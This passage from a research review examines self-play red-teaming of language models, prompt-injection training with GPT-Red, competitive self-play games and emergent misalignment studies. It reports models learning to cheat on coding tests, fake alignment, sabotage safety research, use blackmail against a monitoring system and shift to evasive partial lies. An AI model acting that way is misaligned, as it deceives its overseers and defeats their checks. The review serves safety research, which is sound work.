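Paulus and colleagues object that sharing weights can entangle the two objectives. Their system, AdvGame, uses separate models, but it also differs from the one-model systems in its rewards. A judge picks the better of two outputs instead of giving each an absolute score, and it can apply different standards to attacks and answers. A comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam would therefore reflect differences in the rewards and the judge as well as in whether the weights are shared.

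Separate weights also let each role start from a suitable model. AdvGame, for example, pairs an abliterated attacker with a defender that keeps its safety training. A shared model has only one starting point. In Self-RedTeam, the abliterated Llama refused less often than the ordinary one when asked to write attacks, but it had to relearn safety and did not fully recover. After self-play, it gave harmful answers to 39.6% of the DAN prompts, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary Llama.

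Separate models also make the order of training easier to control. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, first trains its attacker alone, which can't affect the separate defender. With shared weights, the model would begin defensive training after practising only attack, and that training would have to reverse any loss of safety from the practice.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduces WaltzRL, which jointly trains two agents to collaborate on safety. Because the agents cooperate, neither earns a reward for making the other produce harm. The results therefore have little bearing on whether one model can learn both attack and defence, though they could show whether safety training needs an opponent.

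OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest of these systems. Wallace and colleagues built it mostly for prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user's wishes. During training, GPT-Red can edit one such item. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing its original task. The two rewards usually aren't exact opposites.

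Wallace and colleagues give no reason for separate weights when they describe their algorithm, but the choice fits their aims. They want an attacker they can use on any model, including future ones, and they use it for testing as well as training. They also mix in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker keeps its general abilities, much as Liu and colleagues mix in chat examples.

The GPT-Red results compare attacking skill before and after attack training. Neither Self-RedTeam nor Safety Self-Play makes this comparison for success rates. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding assistant, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, its starting point, found attacks on the easy tasks at a similar pace. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept finding more attacks. Because GPT-Red's weights began as those of a safety-trained product, researchers could also test both models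 on ordinary harmful requests to see whether attack training had made GPT-Red less safe.

The defender that benefited, GPT-5.6, never shared weights with its attacker during this training. When GPT-Red attacked it in a test modelled on a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. A model can therefore become much more robust without practising attack itself. It is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and previous models in the series may also have trained on attacks from the earlier version of GPT-Red used to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on harmful requests, the focus of Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play.

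### An attacker with only one opponent

In preliminary runs, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender that was also learning, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They give no figures for this, but found that using more defenders helped, especially when the defenders were good at resisting different kinds of attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Attack 1 works 90% of the time on defender A and 10% on defender B. Attack 2 works 10% of the time on A and 90% on B. Attack 3 works 60% of the time on both. An attacker that meets only A should use attack 1. If it meets each defender half the time and can't tell which one it faces, it should use attack 3, because attacks 1 and 2 each average 50%. If it can send a few test messages first, it should find out which defender it faces and then choose attack 1 or 2, for a success rate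 of 90%. An attacker that faces several defenders therefore benefits from investigating its target. It would gain nothing from investigating if one attack worked 90% of the time on both defenders, so it helps for the defenders to have different strengths.

Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to the defender. The test doesn't compare this attacker with one trained against only one defender, so the evidence that training against a single defender narrows an attacker's attacks comes from the preliminary runs.

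When a model plays only itself, the attacker faces a single defender. That defender changes, and each time it learns to resist an attack, the attacker has to find another. This can produce different attacks over time without producing a wide range at any one time. But in OpenAI's preliminary runs, the attacker's range of attacks narrowed even though its single defender was also changing.

Self-RedTeam's attacks fit this account fairly well. They use a wider range of tactics than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which shows the advantage of a changing opponent but not how one changing opponent compares with several. Liu and colleagues found that near the end of self-play, five of the 35 tactics on the published list accounted for 99% of the attacks, and the three most common for 82%. The defender was therefore practising against a small part of the list, though some of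 the other tactics may work badly.

Safety Self-Play's store of failures doesn't fill this gap, because the attacker always writes for the current defender. The system's high variety score is also less informative than it appears. Wang and colleagues measured variety by how few words and phrases the attacks share, so an attacker that reworded one tactic many times would still score well.

The narrowing comes from having one opponent, and OpenAI saw it with separate weights. A shared model could avoid it by also attacking several frozen models from other developers while defending only against its own attacks, so its attacker would have to learn more than its own weaknesses. The game would no longer be a simple zero-sum one, and the frozen models would use some of the memory that sharing was meant to save, though far less than models in training would.

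### No comparison holds everything else fixed

None of the published comparisons holds model size, data and compute fixed. Wang and colleagues come closest because their one-model and two-model versions use the same method and appear to use the same goals and judge. But Wang and colleagues don't report how large the separate models were or how much training each received, and the defenders in the two versions faced different attacks.

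The comparison by La Malfa and colleagues instead favors separate models on attack, because their attackers did better than Self-RedTeam's, but it also changed more than whether the roles shared weights. The two findings are compatible, since a shared model could be the better defender and the worse attacker. When each system's attackers faced the other's defenders, the success rates also depended on how strong those defenders were, so the lead of La Malfa and colleagues' attackers could partly reflect weaker Self-RedTeam defenders.

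Comparisons across papers are even less useful, because two systems with separate weights can differ by more than Wang and colleagues' one-model and two-model versions do. In their main results on Qwen, MART, an older method that develops an attacker and a defender together in separate roles, had an average attack success rate of 12.9%. Their own two-model version averaged 6.2%.

A fair test would train three versions of the same safety-trained model: one that shares its weights between the two roles, one with a full copy for each role, and one with a frozen base and a small set of added weights for each role. All three would use the same judge and seeds and play the same number of rounds. Researchers would then test each defender on plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless ones, and test every attacker against the same outside models. Liu and colleagues report that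 one of their runs takes two to four hours on four processors, so five runs of each version would take roughly 30 to 60 hours on the same machine, plus whatever time the second copy adds.

If the shared defender did better, researchers could train a defence-only copy on the shared model's recorded attacks, as suggested earlier for Self-RedTeam. This would help to show whether the shared defender did better because it also wrote attacks or because it practised on better ones. If better attacks were the reason, any model could gain the same advantage by training on them.

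## What do competitive games that one model plays against itself show?

A language model that plays both sides of a competitive game can improve at the game and also at mathematics and general reasoning. But in the main studies, no model was trained in one role and then tested in the other, so the results are weak evidence on whether learning to attack helps or harms defence. There is even weaker evidence on whether a habit such as misleading an opponent spreads beyond the game. One group tested for this, but on a model that had trained against a fixed opponent instead of itself.

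### A game about a secret word

Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) introduced a conversation game called Adversarial Taboo in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence*. The attacker receives a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it in conversation. The defender has to give relevant replies while trying to work out the word before saying it by accident, and has one chance to announce a guess. A judge program checks each sentence and counts variants such as plurals as the word itself.

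Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) later trained language models on the game in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. They made wrong guesses more costly:

| Event | Yao and colleagues' rules | Cheng and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| The defender says the word in conversation | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| The defender announces the right word | Defender wins | Defender wins |
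| The defender announces a wrong word | Play continues, with no guesses left | Attacker wins |
| The turns run out | The defender must use any remaining guess; if it has none or is wrong, tie | Tie |

Suppose the word is "umbrella". The attacker mentions a trip to London in November and asks what to pack. The defender suggests a warm coat and waterproof shoes, which is safe. The attacker replies that the coat has no hood and asks how to keep their hair dry on a long walk. If the defender recommends an umbrella, the attacker wins. If it recommends a hat, play continues. If the defender notices that both questions lead towards rain, it can announce "umbrella" and win. If it announces "raincoat", it loses under Cheng and colleagues' rules, but under the original rules it only uses up its guess.

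The attacker needs to know which ideas lead people to the word, and the defender needs the same knowledge to trace those ideas back to it. Practice in one role could therefore plausibly help in the other.

Yao and colleagues wrote their players' strategies by hand. In one set of tests, an attacker that asked directly about the word won 99.5% of rounds against a question-answering system that simply replied. Once the system began guessing as soon as it was confident of an answer, it won 59.9% of rounds. The attacker then won 70.8% by asking about related ideas, and 55.7% after the defender became more careful. Human defenders who knew the rules also struggled, winning 10% of their 50 games against a program and losing 46%.

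### How Cheng and colleagues trained one model in both roles

In SPAG, Cheng and colleagues' method, a model develops its own strategies by playing both roles. They used two open models, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and the Chinese model Baichuan-2-13B. Each role prompt contains a description of the whole game, the conversation so far, and finally a statement of which player the model is. Only the attacker's prompt contains the secret word. The researchers used GPT-4 to reword the prompts into eight versions so that the model wouldn't depend on one wording.

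These models couldn't follow the rules reliably at first, so Cheng and colleagues had them imitate a stronger model, GPT-4, which played itself once for each of 30,000 common words. They sorted the games by winner and trained their models to reproduce the winner's moves in each role. Then a frozen copy of the model played both sides of new games, with secret words from a list of 50,000. The model learned from the finished games, and a new copy of it played the next round. They ran three such rounds. In this offline training, the opponent stays the same until a whole batch of games is over, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender adapt to each other at every step.

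The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the defender gets the opposite. The method divides each player's reward among that player's turns, giving each turn 1.25 times as much as the one before because later moves probably affected the result more. In a three-turn win, if the shares add up to 1, the winner's turns get about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41.

Cheng and colleagues train only on the winner's moves, because they found that negative advantages made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. Training therefore never directly makes a losing move less probable. The formula averages the attacker's wins and the defender's wins separately and weights the two averages equally, which balances the roles much as Self-RedTeam's per-role normalisation does. If the attacker won 900 of 1,000 games, each of the defender's wins would count nine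 times as much as each of the attacker's. A further term trains the model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions and replies, to protect its other abilities.

### How much of SPAG's gain came from self-play

Cheng and colleagues tested the models on seven reasoning benchmarks and on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They summarised the eight scores with a geometric mean, which is the eighth root of their product. The results were:

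| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Alpaca only, best of three versions | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Self-play training includes Alpaca data, so the fairest comparison is imitation followed by training on Alpaca. One round of self-play beat this baseline by 0.5 points on LLaMA and 0.3 on Baichuan, and three rounds beat it by 1.4 and about 1. More than half of the total gain therefore came from copying GPT-4 and practising on general instructions. The gains from self-play are consistent across both models but small, and the scores are reported without a measure of variation between runs. Baichuan's MMLU score also fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

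Two cooperative guessing games served as another control. In 20 Questions, one player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions, and in Guess My City, one player identifies a city. After imitation and self-play, LLaMA scored 47.8 with 20 Questions and 48.8 with Guess My City, both below its starting score. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for using a competitive game. But in 20 Questions, imitation lowered the score to 46.4, and self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, about the same as the 1.5 points that one round of Taboo self-play added after imitation. In Guess My City, self-play lowered the score by 0.7. So it isn't clear that self-play was useful because the game was competitive.

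To measure game skill, Cheng and colleagues had each saved model play GPT-4 on 168 test words, once in each role. The average win rate rose with every round of training, but an average over both roles could rise even if the model got worse in one of them. They also paired attackers with defenders saved at different stages, which avoids the ambiguity of win rates recorded during training. Later defenders did better in these games. This shows that the model learned to defend while also learning to attack, but not that the attack practice helped.

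The attack practice may not have involved much deception. In one game printed in the paper, after two rounds of self-play, the attacker's secret word was "vaccine". The attacker asked, as in a quiz, for the name of the substance that people receive by injection to help fight disease, and the defender guessed correctly. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the models had learned unsafe behaviour, but they warn that models could learn to cheat or bluff in such games and advise developers to check the safety of self-trained models thoroughly.

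### SPIRAL's separate baseline for each role

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses three simpler games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has only three cards. Each player gets one, the third stays hidden, and the players can bet, check, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade five resources that are worth different amounts to each of them. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques worked on both *SPIRAL* and Self-RedTeam.

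One set of weights plays both sides, and a system prompt specifies which player the model is. The model learns during play, without examples from a stronger model. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winner receives 1 and the loser −1. The algorithm applies each player's reward to every turn that player took. The average reward over both roles is therefore always 0, so subtracting it as a baseline would change nothing.

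SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average for each role in each game, six in all:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × latest reward  
advantage = reward − baseline

If the first player wins 70% of games and there are no draws, its baseline settles near 0.4 and the second player's near −0.4. A win then gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player 1.4, because the second player won from the worse position. Self-RedTeam uses the averages of each batch for the same purpose.

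Without the baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and in poker it might write only its bet. Liu, Yu and colleagues say in one place that this happened within 100 training steps and in another that it took 200. The model's score fell from 35% to 12% in mathematics and from 44% to 40% on general reasoning benchmarks, where the score with separate baselines rose from 40% to 47%. The comparison run had no baseline, but it is also a fair test of a shared baseline, which would have stayed at about 0.

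*Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains language models on social games, also uses separate baselines. It attributes the problem with a single baseline to biased updates, but the problem is noise rather than a lasting bias, as with pooled advantages in Self-RedTeam. That noise can be enough to ruin a training run.

### What transferred to mathematics and reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. They compared self-play on all three games with fine-tuning on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played. The average scores, in percent, were:

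| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning on games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (base) | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B (base) | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker 8B (base) | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The training contained no mathematics problems, so these gains transferred from the games. Three runs of the smallest Qwen averaged 44.5, with a spread of 0.5, and doubling the number of games used for fine-tuning hardly helped. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, from the same starting model, scored 46.0, which is 1.5 points more than self-play. Mathematics training followed by games reached 47.9.

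Only the base models made large gains. These models have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. Llama and the DeepSeek-trained model, which already had such training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models probably learned, in part, to follow the rules and work through problems in an orderly way. Before self-play training, games lasted fewer than two moves on average. At that stage, the 4B Qwen won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player making random moves won 24.5%.

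Self-play improved the model's reasoning, but learning to beat a fixed opponent didn't. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the 4B Qwen on Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its average reasoning score was 33.4%, slightly below where it started. With self-play on the same game, the score reached 43.4%. They attribute the difference to the changing opponent, since a model can beat a fixed one by exploiting its particular weaknesses.

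They also used GPT-4.1 to look for shared ways of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates of reasoning by cases are suggestive, but models solve mathematics problems this way without any poker practice, so the similarity doesn't show that one caused the other.

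### Win rates by role in SPIRAL

Overall win rates don't show how each role's results changed. At all three reported stages, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. But in games against its current self, the first player's share of wins rose from 42.7% before training to 62.4% after 400 steps.

This needn't mean that the model got worse as second player. The second player's early lead may have come from first players losing on illegal moves, which became rarer. But with perfect play, tic-tac-toe is a draw and Kuhn poker slightly favours the second player, so play near an equilibrium wouldn't produce a growing first-player lead in either game. The figures combine all three games, so negotiation could account for some of the lead. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 12.5% to 67.4%, so it improved overall. Splitting that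 result by role would show whether it improved in both.

### Later work on hidden-role games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on games with more players and more deliberate deception. In Werewolves, for example, two players are secretly on the werewolf side, and the other four have to find them through discussion and votes. The researchers also trained on two similar games and held out three more for testing. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on winning turns by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with each game's result as the reward.

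The study compared three arrangements. In the first, the model played one seat on a team with frozen copies of itself, against a team run by Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the second, it ran a whole team against Gemma. In the third, self-play, it ran both teams, and each team had its own advantages. Self-play began well, raising the model's win rate against Gemma on the training games from 56.7% to 68.6% after 40 steps, although the model had never played Gemma in training.

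Near step 90, self-play collapsed, and the model's replies ran on until they reached the length limit. It collapsed the same way when the researchers restarted the run. Without baselines, SPIRAL failed in the opposite way, producing almost no text. In the self-play run, the two teams already had separate advantages, so balancing the roles wasn't enough to keep training stable. The single-seat runs all finished without a collapse, and He and colleagues used that setup for their main results.

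In the main run, the same weights learned to play both the hidden side and the majority that searches for it. These are the win rates over all six games, in percent, before and after 180 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Side | Against Gemma, before → after | Against Qwen3.8 27B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 44.4 → 61.1 | 40.8 → 57.2 |
| Hidden | 51.9 → 74.4 | 37.5 → 37.5 |

The model never played against Qwen3.8 in training. Its skill at finding hidden players carried over to the new opponent, but its skill at staying hidden didn't at all. This fits OpenAI's finding that an attacker can specialise in one opponent's weaknesses, and is a reason not to judge an attacker only by its success against its training partner. It also shows that two roles can generalise very differently even when they share all their weights. He and colleagues don't report win rates for each side in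 the self-play version.

### Could a habit of misleading spread outside the game?

SPIRAL's failed run is evidence that habits learned in games can spread to other tasks. The model learned to stop reasoning while playing games, and then stopped reasoning on mathematics problems too. No role prompt confined the habit to the games. Both players had drifted towards short replies, so neither role's training opposed the change.

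The toy model of the two roles supports the same conclusion. If both roles push a behaviour up with strength 1, instead of pushing in opposite directions, after the same ten steps the general tendency, *a*, is 2 and the role-dependent part, *b*, is 0. The toy model then shows the behaviour 88% of the time whatever its prompt. A habit that is rewarded in both roles, such as bluffing in poker, should therefore spread more easily than one rewarded in only one role. This prediction comes from a model with only two numbers, and a real model can also learn to tell a poker game from an ordinary conversation.

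SPIRAL's closest test of this question is Truth and Deception, a game that the model did not train on. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. After training on all three training games, the model won 84.0% of its Truth and Deception games against Gemini, up from 49.6%. But a model that had practised only tic-tac-toe, which involves no lying, won 79.9%, so most of the gain can't come from learning to deceive. The win rate also combines results from both roles. Even a large gain in the misleading role would only show skill at a game that requires deception. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test honesty or safety in ordinary use.

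He and colleagues tested honesty outside their games using AI-LieDar, a set of assistant conversations in which the model has a reason to hide bad news. Before any training, the 4B Qwen told outright lies in 62% of the conversations. Fine-tuning on winning turns reduced this to 47%, and 240 steps of reinforcement learning reduced it to 31%. During reinforcement learning, partial lies, in which the model concealed something or was evasive, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed, at about a quarter.

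The same shift appeared in the games. When the model played on the hidden side, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while the share containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%. The model moved from claims that others could disprove to accusations that they couldn't. Results outside the games suggest that this preference spread. A test that counted only outright lies would have scored the change as an improvement in honesty.

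It's harder to say which role taught the model this. The hidden side benefits from deception that is difficult to expose, but the majority side checks claims, which could also teach a model to avoid statements that are easy to check. He and colleagues could separate the two effects by training one model only on the hidden side and another only on the majority side, then giving both the AI-LieDar test. A third model, trained the same way on games without hidden roles, would show how much further training alone changes the score. The model was also trained against Gemma, so the result doesn't show whether self-play would have the same effect.

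### How the games differ from red-teaming

In Taboo and SPIRAL's games, both roles reward similar skills, and neither requires harmful content. A better poker player is usually better from both seats, so training pushes the shared weights in much the same direction for each role. In self-play red-teaming, the two roles push the weights in opposite directions on harmful requests. The gains in the games therefore show that opposite rewards need not prevent learning when the roles need similar skills, but not that one model can hold two conflicting attitudes to the same request.

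Fixed rules decide who wins these games, so a model can't earn rewards by fooling a judge model, as it can in red-teaming, though it could still exploit a badly designed game. A game like tic-tac-toe doesn't reward a model for keeping its refusals, so training on such games could accidentally weaken them in a safety-trained model. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Liu, Yu and colleagues checked for this.

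SPIRAL trained one of its models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model Self-RedTeam started from. Researchers could give SPIRAL's trained Llama the plain requests from WildGuardTest. If its rate of harmful answers were well above the original Llama's 6.3%, then competitive self-play can weaken refusals even when no role involves harm. In that case, a similar rise in a red-teaming model wouldn't by itself be evidence of role leakage.

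## In other experiments, does training for a harmful role spread beyond it?

Training a model to behave harmfully often changes its behaviour in other settings too. A training prompt that asks for the harmful behaviour, or gives a good reason for it, usually reduces this spread. But the behaviour tends to return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt, sometimes even when the resemblance is loose. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on fixed examples, so it applies only partly to self-play.

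### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with programs that contained security holes. The users in the examples hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model act against its developers' intentions much more widely.

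The usual test is eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and judge models mark the answers. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble coding tasks, so the behaviour was partly tied to the setting it was trained in. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's coding models.

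Betley and colleagues also trained models on control data. Secure programs written for the same requests didn't cause the problem, and neither did the original insecure programs when the user asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. In the second case only the requests differed from the harmful data, so they had to be the reason for the different result. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant has bad intentions.

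That is encouraging for self-play, because the attacker's role prompt in Self-RedTeam also gives a purpose, helping developers find weaknesses. But the control didn't fully hold up when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and put the usual questions inside a message about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The message also stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Over seven training runs, the models gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time on average, and almost never to the plain questions. Models trained on secure code gave almost none either way. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose kept the behaviour out of ordinary conversation, but mentioning a similar purpose in the prompt could trigger it.

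A meaningless marker can confine misaligned answers to the prompts that contain it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 secure ones, adding a marker of this kind to the user's message for the insecure half. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers when it was absent. When they instead trained on insecure code alone, with the marker as the system prompt for every example, it did not prevent the misalignment from spreading.

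The secure half of the data probably explains the difference. It showed the model how to behave without the marker, so a model that ignored the marker would have fitted the data badly. Self-play provides a similar contrast by rewarding safe answers outside the attacker's role. That contrast may do more to keep the roles apart than the purpose stated in the attacker's prompt.

### Mixing harmful and safe examples

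Self-RedTeam's training data is a mixture in which roughly one text in six is a harmful attack. Dubiński and colleagues tested mixtures in a similar range by combining insecure code with ordinary helpful replies to users. They then asked the eight questions with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the format of the coding data. The rates of misaligned answers, in percent, were:

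| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The ordinary replies almost eliminated misbehaviour on the standard test, even when they made up only a tenth of the data. With the coding prompt, the models misbehaved in about a quarter to two-fifths of answers. Insecure code had a measurable effect even at 5% of the data.

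The toy model of the two roles predicts this pattern, because opposing pressures cancel only in the general tendency. Dubiński and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results, that safe examples reduce a general tendency to misbehave but leave a conditional one largely in place. When the cue is present, the model misbehaves on all kinds of subjects, not only coding.

For their other mixture, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. The harmful behavior spread to questions that didn't ask for a recipe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. So were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model had learned to connect harm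 with the sea in general, because nothing in its training separated fish dishes from fishing trips.

A self-play model could separate its two roles just as loosely. The defender's safe answers teach it how to handle the kinds of prompt it receives in training. They don't cover, for example, a request from a novelist who wants a character to talk a chatbot into something, which is closer to the attacker's task.

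Safe training seems to do more when it comes afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary replies. The rate under the coding prompt was then only 0.41%, concentrated in two of the eight questions. Self-RedTeam trains both roles at once until the final step. Its developers could add a period of defence-only training at the end, but the attacker might then begin to refuse, which would make the model useless for further rounds.

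### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Two papers from October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the same method. When training data contains an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The developer removes the instruction at test time, and the model then shows less of the behaviour than if it had been trained on the unchanged data.

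Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example had a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They then added one general instruction, which described the model as a "malicious, evil assistant", to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and it greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three.

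However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Tan and colleagues think this is because the instruction described general malice instead of insecure code. For an attacker, the equivalent would be a role prompt that keeps the model from becoming generally hostile but doesn't stop it from, say, phrasing things manipulatively in other conversations.

They propose that a behaviour the prompt already makes likely puts less pressure on the model to change. The toy model's logistic function gives a simple version of this. When training raises the probability P of an action, the push on the underlying number is proportional to 1 − P. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of coding tasks by default and 80% when a prompt tells it to. Learning from an example of cheating then exerts a push of 0.98 without the prompt and 0.20 with it, so the general tendency to cheat moves about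 a fifth as far with the prompt.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of data. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen base model on coding solutions that hard-coded the visible test's answer and failed on other inputs. When the training prompts included an instruction to pass only the provided test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Two of the four instructions they tried left it better at the task than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

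The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked, but telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective. To choose an instruction, Wichers and colleagues suggest measuring before training how strongly each candidate brings out the behaviour. In four of the five cases they checked, instructions that brought it out more strongly protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour, probably because the model hadn't learned to follow instructions.

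If this guide holds for red-teaming, an attacker's role prompt should protect best in models that readily write attacks when told to. This would favour Qwen over the ordinary Llama, whose attackers often refused. Liu and colleagues' results showed a possible leak on plain requests only in the ordinary Llama. This may be noise, but the ordinary Llama is where we would expect a leak, given the inoculation results.

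### Misalignment from reward hacking

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for cheating on coding tasks, a more natural cause than deliberate training on insecure code. The models learned to cheat, and then did worse things that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to share their developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. This training is closer to self-play than Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning, because the models learned from rewards for their own outputs.

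The Anthropic researchers also tried inoculation, using a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable on these tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. The prompt was present both when the model wrote its answers and when it learned from them, as the attacker's role prompt is in self-play. When the researchers instead added the permission to finished examples and fine-tuned on those, the misalignment still spread.

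After ordinary safety training, the models that had learned to cheat behaved well on tests that resembled a chat, but kept up to 70% of their earlier misalignment on some tests in which they carried out tasks as agents. Self-RedTeam's and Safety Self-Play's safety tests are all conversations, so good scores on them can't rule out a leak from the attacker role that shows up when the model uses tools or acts over many steps.

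*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. The misalignment evaluations included one scenario where the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that didn't.

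They ran each condition five times, which makes this fairly good evidence. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

They also tried to build the protection into the model's beliefs by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training. They used no special prompt during the later reinforcement learning. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So a self-play model that describes its attacks as legitimate safety work isn't necessarily protected from the effects of writing them.

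### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

Inoculated models can behave badly under prompts that seem unrelated to harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about an evil assistant. System prompts telling the model to be honest or to seek the truth then brought out misaligned answers, but they did not do so in the untrained model or in one trained on secure code.

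In a second experiment, on a model that had learned to answer as Adolf Hitler, the effect was large. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models by training them with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. With no system prompt at test time, seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt restored, the models did so in nearly 100% of answers on average. A prompt forbidding unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. The strength of each prompt's effect varied widely between runs.

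Other experiments have also found that harmful behaviour can spread beyond the cue it was trained with. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked harmful training data with an invented word. Misbehaviour returned under prompts that resembled this cue, often even when they negated the word or replaced it with English synonyms. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why such triggers are hard to guess. In two Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly were those that put the model into an internal state similar to its state in training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did, but the result is only a correlation.

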